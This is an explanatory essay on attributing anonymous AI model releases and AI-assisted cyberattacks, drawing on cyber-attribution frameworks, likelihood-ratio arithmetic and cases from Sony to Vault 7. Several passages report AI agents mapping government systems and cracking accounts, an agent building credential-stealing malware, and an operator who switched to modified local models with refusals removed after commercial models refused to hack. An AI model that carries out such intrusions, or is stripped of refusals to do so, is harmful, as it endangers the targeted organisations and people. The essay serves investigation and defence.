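# Attributing anonymous releases and misuse of AI models to responsible actors

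## What has to be established: the model, the operator and the responsible party

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, with a stated degree of confidence. Courts, intelligence agencies and security firms do this for crimes, sabotage and break-ins to computer networks. AI models have added two kinds of case. Someone may publish a model without saying who made it or how they obtained it, or may hide their identity while using a model to break into systems or deceive people. Investigators then have to work back from the evidence, such as the published files or traces on a victim's machines, to a person or organisation.

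By the start of November 2026, an account named burner22 had opened a page on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. In *numbat*, burner22 describes the files there as an unfinished version of the next large model from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, copied during training. The claim is unconfirmed. burner22 does not explain how the files got out and tells readers not to ask.

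A few months earlier, over four days in July, hackers had used AI agents to attack the Taiwanese government. The Israeli firm Dream said the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the hackers were overseas. The ministry also named OpenClaw, but OpenClaw is software for running agents and works with many different models, so naming it doesn't identify the model used. Experts suspect the hackers were from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm that.

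The question "who was behind it?" combines three separate questions: which model was involved, who released or operated it, and who is answerable for what happened.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If Anthropic compared burner22's files with its own and found a match, that would identify the model, but the uploader could still be an employee, an intruder, or a stranger who got the files third-hand. Whether the company should answer for losing the files would be a separate question. If the files turned out to be fake, the uploader would still be unknown.

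A case from late November 2026 shows the same gap. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises findings by the security firm JFrog about an account that had published a program for stealing passwords and keys, disguised as a language model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and sent that machine's secrets to the internet. They showed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and included its API key, the secret string a provider uses to recognise a paying customer. The model's name narrows the search very little, since anyone with an account can use GPT-5.4. The key is a much better lead because it belongs to one account, although it could have been stolen.

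### Lin's three levels

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), the security scholar Herbert Lin draws similar distinctions for hacking. He separates attribution to a machine, to the human intruder at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his invented example, a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George has taken control of Karen's computer from a keyboard in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, had dinner two weeks earlier with Ivan, a friend high up in the FSB, Russia's security service. Ivan complained about some activity at the San Francisco site, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

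Finding the machines takes technical work and some legal help. Records in San Francisco show the internet address of Karen's computer, and public registries show which internet company manages that address. Investigators may get the subscriber's name from the company with a subpoena. With a search warrant, they can examine the computer, where they may find malicious software that keeps contacting an address in Greece. Any of these steps can fail. The company may have deleted its logs or share one address among many customers, and if Karen lived in Brazil, the investigators would need Brazilian permission.

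Investigators cannot prove from technical traces that George was at the Greek keyboard, because somebody else could have been using his password, so they need other clues. In Lin's story, the malicious software is of a kind that mostly Chinese hackers have used, and eight days before the attack George had asked about the site's security on a private forum that US intelligence was secretly reading. Lin thinks that no single clue is likely to be definitive, and that a case needs either many weak clues or a few strong ones.

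Even a photograph of George typing would not show who he was acting for. Lin distinguishes "who did it?" from "who is to blame?" and thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. By convention, states are responsible for what their armed forces do, so if a warship fires a missile and its government blames a rogue captain, the government has to prove it. Lin finds no comparable agreement for cyber incidents, so naming the responsible party requires a political judgement as well as the facts.

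Investigators do not always establish these levels in order. Lin gives the example of a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant on a group it named APT1, which had spied on companies for years. Mandiant tied the machines to Shanghai through blocks of internet addresses and keyboards set to simplified Chinese. It was sure of several online personas but much less sure of the real names behind them. Yet it had high confidence that the organisation was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location all fitted. The one alternative it left open was a secret group of Chinese speakers doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. The evidence was therefore weakest at the middle level, the identity of the individuals, but the finding about the responsible party did not depend on it. Similarly, investigators of an anonymous model release could easily identify the laboratory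 that trained the model long before the person who leaked it.

Lin's scheme fits AI cases fairly well, with two adjustments. The first is needed because the question "Which model?" has no exact counterpart in the scheme. One model can run on thousands of machines at once, so identifying it is less like identifying a particular machine than like identifying the make of a crowbar used in a burglary, which is a stronger clue when fewer people own that make.

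The other adjustment concerns the person at the keyboard, because there is none when an agent does the work. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* leaves room for this, since it describes the perpetrator as "often a human being". But someone still chose the goal and connected the tools, and that person or organisation, the operator, is the one to look for. O'Brien (2026), in *Unprecedented*, quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools making much the same point about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards."

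### Who holds the weights, and who holds the records

How much an investigator can establish in an AI case depends heavily on where the model was running. A model consists of its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers set during training, and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without further help from its maker.

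Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models private. These hosted models run on a provider's servers, and customers reach them through an account. Because every request goes to those servers, the provider can record its text and time, along with the customer's account, payment details and internet address. Engineers call such automatic records of a system's use telemetry.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The download site can count downloads (Hugging Face counted 5,846 for burner22's files in the previous month), but it has no record of what people do with the files afterwards. Requests stay on the user's own machine, and the user can keep or delete any log. The user can also change the model, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The same applies to a restricted model once its weights leak, as happened with Meta's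 LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu.

| Where the model runs | Who can record its use | What an investigator can try |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Ask the developer, or compel it by law |
| Another company's servers | That company; the developer may have nothing | Ask or compel the host |
| Computers the user rents | The user; the rental firm has billing and network records | Identify the customer through the rental firm |
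| The user's own computers | The user alone | Seize the machine, or find one left open to the internet |

Some users move back up this table because their model is too large to run on hardware they own. According to burner22, just holding the weights of numbat takes about 85 of Amazon's specialised AI chips. Few people own that kind of hardware, and those who rent it leave records with the rental firm.

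The company that holds complete records may also be anonymous. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Its provider was anonymous and, according to *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026), kept every prompt. Anyone investigating misuse of Ox Alpha would have had to identify the provider before asking for its logs, unless OpenRouter knew who it was and was willing to tell them.

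A single attack can involve both commercial models and locally run ones, which leave records in different places. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the research unit of the security firm Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The operator used commercial models to build the system. Those models refused to do the hacking itself, and several responded with requests for proof that it was legal, so the operator switched to modified models on local machines, which refused less but also worked less well. Providers could therefore hold records of the preparation, but the only log of the attack was the operator's own. Acronis could reconstruct the whole operation because the operator had left the infrastructure open to inspection. Investigators cannot count on that mistake, which a more careful operator would have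 avoided.

### How sure is sure enough

Findings about responsibility are nearly always uncertain, and investigators express that uncertainty in two ways. The first is probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. The second is a confidence level, which describes how well supported the judgement is, including the quality of the sources and the gaps in them. ODNI forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence because readers confuse them. An analyst might think it likely that a certain group ran an attack but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one informant.

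Private firms have borrowed the confidence levels. Sophos, a security company, reserves "high confidence" for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. It warns that even these judgements may be wrong. It uses "moderate confidence" for information that is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration.

These definitions are sensible, but there is no common test for applying them. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues point out in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* that there is no internationally recognised forensic process for reaching a given level of confidence, and that attributions more often than not rest on limited evidence and the accuser's reputation. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study of how states accuse one another, found only a few instances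 in which they stated a level of confidence or likelihood.

Many of the techniques for AI models produce a number, which allows something more exact. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspect is responsible than if not. It works on odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

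posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in and the posterior odds are those after it.

Suppose that exactly one of a provider's 1,000 customers wrote a piece of malicious code, and nothing yet distinguishes them. The prior odds against any given customer are 1 to 999. A test of coding style catches 95% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, which is its false positive rate. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95, which raises the odds to 95 to 999. That is a probability of only about 9%, because the test will probably flag the culprit but will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent customers.

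Nearly all the improvement comes from lowering the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a match | Expected false matches among 999 | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 1 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 0.001% | 95,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% while leaving the false positive rate at 1% would raise the probability that a match is correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. A claim that a method "catches 95% of cases" is therefore nearly useless for attribution without the false positive rate. Showing that this rate is low takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001%, a tester needs about 300,000 innocent cases with no false matches.

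Shortening the list of suspects also makes a match more reliable. If account records had already cut the 1,000 customers to ten, the same mediocre test would make a match right about 91% of the time. Lin's remark about many weak clues rests on the same arithmetic, in which likelihood ratios multiply, but they do so only when the clues are independent. Someone planting a false flag, evidence meant to make another party look responsible, would fake Chinese keyboard settings and Shanghai working hours together, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. A false positive rate measured on innocent people whom nobody was trying to frame doesn't account for such deception either. The calculation also assumes that the culprit is on the list. If the code's author was never a customer, the 1% test would still wrongly match about ten of the 1,000 customers.

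Most of what burner22 offers as proof is weak evidence for the same reason. On the page, burner22 points out that the name numbat appeared in leaked Anthropic source code in March 2026, that the model's design is what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, and that the files are consistent with one another down to the rounding of individual numbers. All of this would be true of a genuine leak, but a competent forger could have read the name in the leaked code, would naturally have picked the expected design, and could have used software to generate consistent files. The likelihood ratio of each item is therefore not far above 1.

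The most obvious argument against the files' authenticity is about as weak. burner22 claims roughly 14 trillion parameters (individual weights), while Hugging Face displays 6.8 trillion. The file format could explain the gap, because it packs two numbers into each byte, and a counter that treats each byte as one number would show about half the true total. Comparing the files with Anthropic's own copy would provide much stronger evidence, but it would require the company's cooperation.

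## How hacks are attributed, and how the findings are disputed

Governments were tracing state-backed hackers in the late 1990s, and their methods are the obvious starting point for AI cases. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes this work, based on interviews with investigators and published reports from security firms.

### From traces to a sponsor

An investigation usually begins with signs of a break-in, such as an internet address or domain name that an attacker has used before. Another sign is the hash of a known malicious file, a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so investigators can use it to search thousands of machines for copies. They also look for patterns of behaviour, such as deceptive emails in one style to junior staff, followed by remote log-ins. Investigators use these traces to work out how the intruder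 got in and what they wanted. The code used in one spying operation exposed in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests the intruder was a government rather than a criminal stealing credit-card details.

Investigators then compare the intrusion with earlier ones. Attackers reuse servers and code to save effort, so two break-ins that share something rare probably have the same author. Common hacking tools are very weak evidence because many groups use them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a spying program called Duqu. Hardly anyone else could have had that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Investigators can also use working hours as evidence. American prosecutors who charged five Chinese army officers in 2014 noted that the officers' control servers went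 quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that hours and language settings are easy to fake.

When several intrusions look like the work of one team, analysts give the team a name, such as APT1. Each security firm has its own method for deciding which intrusions belong together, so a campaign may look larger in one firm's reports than in another's.

A named group is only a pattern of activity, and connecting it to people usually depends on a mistake by the hackers. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to someone called Chen Ping. Hartley found Chen's blogs and an online photo album, in which a folder named "office" held pictures of military hats and buildings. From these he worked out an address in Shanghai, the headquarters of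 the Chinese army's Unit 61486. Security firms disagree about how far to trust this kind of research, and Rid and Buchanan found FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical of it than other leading companies.

Linking people to a sponsor often takes evidence from outside the network. In 1998 American investigators discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The investigators began with the digital traces, then added evidence that private firms rarely have, including intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the operation, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with a reasonable level of certainty.

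### The Q Model

Rid and Buchanan organise attribution into the Q Model. Its tactical level covers how the break-in worked. At the operational level, analysts combine technical findings with other information and develop competing explanations of what the attack was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. The strategic level covers who is responsible and why they did it, and senior officials should challenge the analysts' conclusions at this stage. Rid and Buchanan count communicating the result, the tail of the Q, as part of attribution because most people will judge the whole investigation by the small part they see.

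These levels are kinds of work, and identifying Lin's machine, intruder or responsible party may take several of them. The work can also start at the top level, as when a political crisis prompts technicians to look for an intrusion that nobody had noticed.

Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical details to motives, because log files can show how an intruder got in but seldom why. That leaves more room for prejudice. In a hypothetical example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. Rid and Buchanan suggest having a separate team repeat the whole analysis when the stakes are high.

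"Attributing Cyber Attacks", by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, is best known for the claim that "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that the quality of an attribution depends on skill, time and money, which governments supply according to how much damage an attack did. Governments also decide when the answer is good enough to act on. An intrusion with no obvious damage may get no investigation. Careful attackers also take longer to find.

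### Sony Pictures: the FBI and its doubters

In late 2014 a group calling itself Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures and leaked confidential emails. The studio was about to release a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and the US government blamed North Korea. Many security experts were unconvinced. A writer for the security firm Bitdefender thought a disgruntled former employee was a much more plausible culprit.

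James Comey, then director of the FBI, replied in a speech in January 2015. He said the hackers had nearly always sent their messages through proxy servers, which conceal the sender's address, but had sometimes forgotten, exposing addresses that only North Korea used. "They don't have the facts that I have," he said of the doubters, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015). *FBI Director Offers New Clues Accusing North Korea Of Sony Hack*, an Associated Press report carried by Talking Points Memo, described the speech as part of an Obama administration effort to overcome persistent scepticism.

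If Comey was right about the addresses, this was strong evidence, because a former employee could hardly have sent messages from them without first breaking into a North Korean computer. But outsiders had to trust the FBI's claims that the messages came from those addresses and that only North Korea used them.

Much more came out in September 2018, when American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* places him in the Lazarus Group, a government-sponsored hacking team, and at Chosun Expo, a front company for the regime. The supporting affidavit, more than 170 pages by the FBI agent Nathan Shields, connects the accounts of an invented person, "Kim Hyon Woo", to Chosun Expo accounts that were linked to Park and opened from North Korean addresses.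 According to the South China Morning Post, the company used free email services for both routine business and phishing.

An insider at Sony would be very unlikely to leave a trail like that, so the case against North Korea is now far stronger than the one the public saw in 2015. Building it took a lot of work. Shields counts about 85 formal requests to foreign countries for evidence in TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in Wannacry Sony attacks*. The case did not lead to an arrest at the time, because Park had gone back to North Korea in 2014 and there was no sign that prosecutors knew where he was.

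### Olympic Destroyer: a planted clue

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now called Olympic Destroyer wiped files on computers connected with the Games. Different analysts blamed Russia, China and North Korea, according to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*.

The evidence against North Korea looked strongest. Kaspersky, a Russian firm, examined an infected server at a hotel near the Games and published its findings on its research site, Securelist. The part of the malware that destroyed data resembled earlier programs by the Lazarus Group. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, though the Lazarus version also renamed each file before deleting it. The analysts considered this a weak link, but then found a much more specific one, an identical "Rich header". Microsoft's programming tools write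 this hidden record into the programs they build, listing which tools and versions produced the parts, so two programs with the same header should come from the same developers.

The analysts checked the header against the program it was in. The header listed parts made with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. But the program referred to a system file that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header. Somebody had copied the first program's header from a Lazarus program.

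A second copy of the malware supported this conclusion. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a machine down. Its Rich header appeared genuine. The analysts think the attackers built this copy in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

An exact match like this would be very strong evidence if nobody forged headers. But an attacker who knows that analysts check headers can easily copy one, so the match may show only whom the attacker wanted to frame. Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February but held back because it seemed too good to be true. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* was similarly cautious because the malware shared code with such different sources that the mixture might be a false flag.

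The forgery failed because header and program contradicted each other. A more careful forger could have avoided this by using the old toolset throughout.

Exposing the forgery also did not reveal who was behind it. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers used a hosting company and a VPN service that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used, but it left open who was responsible. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre.

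### QTFY: a supplier to several groups

On 26 August 2026 the US government seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them. QTRouter hid its users' locations by sending their traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial proxy services. The Justice Department (2026) said that both belonged to QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that the FBI had been investigating since at least 2019.

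The evidence about the group itself is fairly good, partly because QTFY made little effort to hide its name. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI and two military agencies, the NSA and CNMF, reports that the hackers used those initials for themselves and their tools. They also had a Gmail account called qtfy100, which received complaints from victims, including one about an attack on a healthcare organisation during the pandemic. The domains listed in the advisory include xinjiuwei.net, which contains the company's name.

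The telecoms company Lumen had its own traffic records. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes administrators logging in from internet addresses assigned to Nanjing, but cautions that such addresses alone cannot establish where a person is. Lumen had been sharing information with the US government, so its account is not wholly independent of the government's.

The evidence about the sponsor is harder to assess. The FBI, NSA and CNMF report that the company did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, but don't explain how they learned this. They also report that QTFY's members included former soldiers, and they infer from distinctive software identifiers, sent from addresses in China, that government staff in several places used QTRouter. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) lists both the ministry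 and the army as customers. QTFY also traded hacking tools and access to victims' networks on freelance markets. Evidence that QTFY built a platform therefore doesn't show who ordered a given break-in.

This arrangement also makes it harder to group intrusions by attacker. Lumen calls the company a "quartermaster" because various Chinese groups used its network. Two attacks that come through the same servers may be the work of two customers of one supplier. A commercial AI model creates the same difficulty with far more customers.

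The official documents contain some small errors. The Justice Department lists the US Senate among the victims of QTFY's intrusions, but the advisory describes the March 2026 attempt on the Senate as unsuccessful. The advisory also gives the same Chinese name for three different organisations. These errors don't affect the main finding, but outsiders have little else to check. Beijing denied the accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

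### Why governments publish so little

Officials who publish their evidence risk losing its source. After Comey's speech, Just Security pointed out that the Sony hackers were less likely to be sloppy in the same way again. Publication can also end an operation that investigators want to keep watching. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. The hackers in Mandiant's APT1 report stopped for 41 days and took nearly 160 days from its publication to return to their normal level of activity.

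Rid and Buchanan nevertheless think that governments are too secretive, because detailed evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts improve on the analysis, and helps other potential victims protect themselves. They contrast two American accusations. In October 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence of a connection. The charges against the five Chinese officers in 2014 were far more specific, listing the six victims and what the officers had taken. But prosecutors released less forensic detail than Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

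The public record of attributed hacks is a skewed sample. Rid and Buchanan observe that the most convincing published evidence generally came from an attacker's mistake, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented, as are cases that governments preferred to keep quiet. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for attribution from published cases, because that would require knowing who was really responsible in a large and representative set of them.

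### When it is rational to tolerate an attack

Governments may stay silent about an attack for reasons other than secrecy. After Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear facility in Syria, the Syrian government at first kept quiet and did not accuse Israel. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use game theory in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* to work out when such restraint makes sense.

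Their game has an attacker and a victim. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame, meaning that an accusation would hurt it, or invulnerable. A country might be invulnerable because nobody can trace its attack definitively, or because the victim has no suitable way to retaliate. The victim may or may not know which type of attacker it faces.

Take a victim who doesn't know, and who believes with probability *v* that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings a gain *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one costs *C*, for instance in reputation or through retaliation. Doing nothing costs *n*, perhaps because the public is angry. The damage from the attack itself is the same either way, so it drops out. Blaming is better than silence when

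*vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* > −*n*, which rearranges to *v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

Suppose *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1. The victim should then speak up only if it thinks the chance that blame will hurt is above 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold drops to 20%, although the evidence is the same.

A victim should always blame an attacker it knows to be vulnerable, but should blame one it knows to be invulnerable only if silence would do more harm than a futile accusation. The Sony case seems to fit the second situation. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States had no comparable target in North Korea and responded with public blame and largely symbolic sanctions.

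In the model, an attacker who is invulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. The paper concludes that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks. To deter an attacker who is vulnerable to blame, the victim has to reduce what the attacker gains or increase the harm that blame does to the attacker.

This conclusion depends on the model treating a victim that can't convincingly identify its attacker the same as one that can't tell whether blame would hurt. The model also leaves out deliberate false accusations. In practice, better forensics can make an untraceable attacker vulnerable to blame, and they reduce the risk of blaming an innocent country. The model is more useful for explaining why a government might stay silent about an attack it has already traced, and why its silence is poor evidence that it doesn't know who did it.

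### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American specialists read some of the same literature on attribution. A government-affiliated body in Beijing translated Rid and Buchanan's article, and a Chinese army workshop included a briefing on it. The two governments still disagree about accusing each other in public. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) collects papers from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

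One objection in the volume is that accusers show too little evidence, and a legal chapter calls such public attribution "ill-substantiated". Another concerns relations between the two countries. Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai institutes, writes in a foreword that the gap in their understanding of the issue is doing increasing damage. A chapter comparing cyberspace with the sea partly supports the critics. It describes American accusations as inconsistent in who makes them, when, in what words and with what consequences, so the accused state may regard them as politically motivated or unfounded. American companies add to the confusion when they name a culprit without consulting their government.

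The same chapter contains the main counterarguments. Governments often withhold evidence because it would reveal secret capabilities, and they sometimes have to go public to bring charges or impose other costs. A state that never attributes attacks may also be more inclined to retaliate than to use the law or diplomacy. Publishing can also help potential victims, as the QTFY advisory lists hundreds of addresses and domains that other organisations can look for on their own networks. These lists do little to answer the complaint about evidence, because they concern the machines, while China disputes the link to its government. Both American and Chinese officials made public accusations in 2021.

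The chapter's proposed remedy is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet officials raised complaints about dangerous manoeuvres through private channels and met every year to review them. A similar channel for hacking would let one government raise an intrusion before accusing the other in public, and would give the accused a chance to discipline someone who had acted without permission. It would work less well for spying that a government had ordered and intended to continue. The accuser would also still have to decide how much evidence to show the country it suspected. Proposals for an independent attribution body are meant to avoid that problem.

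## How leakers and covert influence campaigns are identified

The owner of leaked material usually knows who had access to it, which gives leak investigators an advantage over those investigating a hack. Investigators confirm that the leaked copy is genuine and try to identify which version it is. They then use audit logs, which record who opened, copied or printed a file, to narrow the list of people with access. They also check whether anyone still on the list has been in contact with the publisher.

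### Reality Winner: six people who printed a report

On 30 May 2017 a news website contacted a US intelligence agency about an upcoming story and gave it a copy of a classified report. The agency confirmed that the report was its own and dated from 5 May. *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), an affidavit by an FBI agent, describes the search for the source. The pages were creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency found from its logs that six people had printed the report. It checked their desk computers and found emails between the website and only one of the six, Reality Winner, a contractor in Augusta, Georgia.

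The emails mattered because the list of suspects was so short. On their own they were weak evidence, because Winner had written them in March, before the report existed, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and many innocent people write to news websites. If half of all leakers but only 2% of innocent staff had such emails on their work computers, the likelihood ratio would be 25. With six equally likely suspects, the emails would then raise the probability that Winner was the source from 17% to 83%. If the suspects were a whole workforce of 10,000, the emails would raise it to only about 0.25%.

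Other evidence pointed to Winner. On 9 May she had searched the classified system, found the report and printed it, although it had nothing to do with her job. It was the only intelligence report she printed that month. The website's reporter had also told an acquaintance at another government contractor that the documents came in the post from Augusta. The affidavit doesn't give the locations of the other five people, so it is hard to judge how much the postmark helped to identify her.

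Winner admitted on 3 June that she had printed the report and mailed it to the website, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017). The FBI had learned of the leak only two days earlier. The inquiry went quickly partly because she had used a printer that kept records. If she had photographed a screen instead, she would not have been among the six people recorded as printing the report.

### Joshua Schulte: rebuilding deleted logs

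On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA had not known that anything was missing. In *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a CIA task force dated the theft to spring 2016 and estimated its size at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force could not be more exact because the network had no system for monitoring users, and staff shared administrators' passwords. It wrote that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of publishing them, the CIA might still have been unaware of the loss.

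Investigators therefore had no reliable list of who had copied what. But they had the published files, which the government traced to a backup of the team's internal wiki made on 3 March 2016. Patrick Leedom, a forensic witness for the prosecution, testified that this was the only backup of the wiki that anyone appeared to have opened after its creation. It was opened on 20 April 2016. Leedom used the surviving records to reconstruct what Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, did that evening. The table follows Leedom's account in the trial transcript, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020).

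| Time | What Schulte did, according to Leedom |
|---|---|
| 5:29 pm | Saved a snapshot, a copy of the wiki's current state |
| 5:35 pm | Returned the wiki to its state on 16 April, before administrators changed the passwords |
| 5:42 to 5:43 pm | Copied the 3 March backup |
| 5:55 to 5:57 pm | Deleted the server's main logs |
| 6:51 pm | Restored the 5:29 snapshot, which erased the wiki's record of the past hour |
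| 6:55 pm | Deleted that snapshot |

Managers had taken away Schulte's administrator rights a few days earlier, but he had left an administrator's session open on the server. He viewed some of the logs before deleting them, and his workstation kept fragments of what it had displayed. Other fragments survived in unused space on the server's disk. He also mistyped the name of one log, so the command to delete it failed.

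The server logs were fairly strong evidence that Schulte had done all this himself, even though staff shared passwords. The server gave each session a number and recorded it with every command. Schulte's session had begun with a login from his own workstation, using his private key. Prosecutors also said that nobody else had logged in with the shared password while the wiki was in its earlier state, according to a filing quoted in emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs In on the Schulte Mistrial Request* (2020).

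The evidence that the files left the building was much weaker. In Leedom's opinion, Schulte had copied the backup, but merely reading it would also have changed its access time. The workstation's log showed a USB stick connected at 5:19 pm, but it also listed a write blocker, which stops a computer from putting data on a drive. If Schulte had plugged the stick in through the blocker, he could not have saved the files on it.

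Schulte represented himself at a retrial in 2022 and told the jury that the government still had no theory about which device he had used. Courthouse News' *Espionage retrial of accused 'Vault 7' leaker moves to jury deliberations* also reports that the prosecutor responded by comparing him to a burglar who makes a key to a bank vault and then deletes the security footage from inside it. This is a good argument that Schulte had something to hide, but a weaker one that he sent the files to WikiLeaks. Shadowproof, a news site, pointed out that prosecutors had no forensic evidence tying him to the publication. According to emptywheel, the FBI had counted 39 searches by Schulte about WikiLeaks between August 2016 and January 2017, compared with three before then. But WikiLeaks was in the news throughout that period because of the US election.

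The first jury, in 2020, could not agree on the theft charges. The second convicted Schulte, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for unrelated child abuse images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

### The Shadow Brokers: no public answer

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, online. Other hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. NotPetya alone caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Westfield's *Ghost hackers* (2026) still treats the group's identity as a mystery.

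Four people with knowledge of the inquiry told Reuters (2016) that investigators at first favoured the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Investigators also looked for insiders. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge amount of secret material, but IBTimes UK reported that the inquiry went beyond him. Nobody has publicly shown that he supplied the Shadow Brokers. After 15 months, officials still did not know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both, according to a New York Times report quoted in Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017).

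The files released by the Shadow Brokers gave investigators far fewer clues than the Vault 7 backup did. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that most of the files dated from around 2013, three years before their release. Some carried identifying information that others lacked, and one set seemed to come from an internal NSA computer. He concluded that the files almost certainly came from several sources within the agency. There may therefore have been no single theft for investigators to find in the logs.

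The tools also differed from Winner's report because the NSA runs such tools against other people's networks, which may leave copies on machines outside the agency. If a stranger found one there, the NSA's access logs would not show it. A company that copies its model's weights to several outside data centres could face the same difficulty after a leak. And because the Shadow Brokers published the files themselves, no journalist gave the agency clues such as a creased copy and a postmark. Investigators may know more than they have made public, but the published evidence doesn't support naming anyone.

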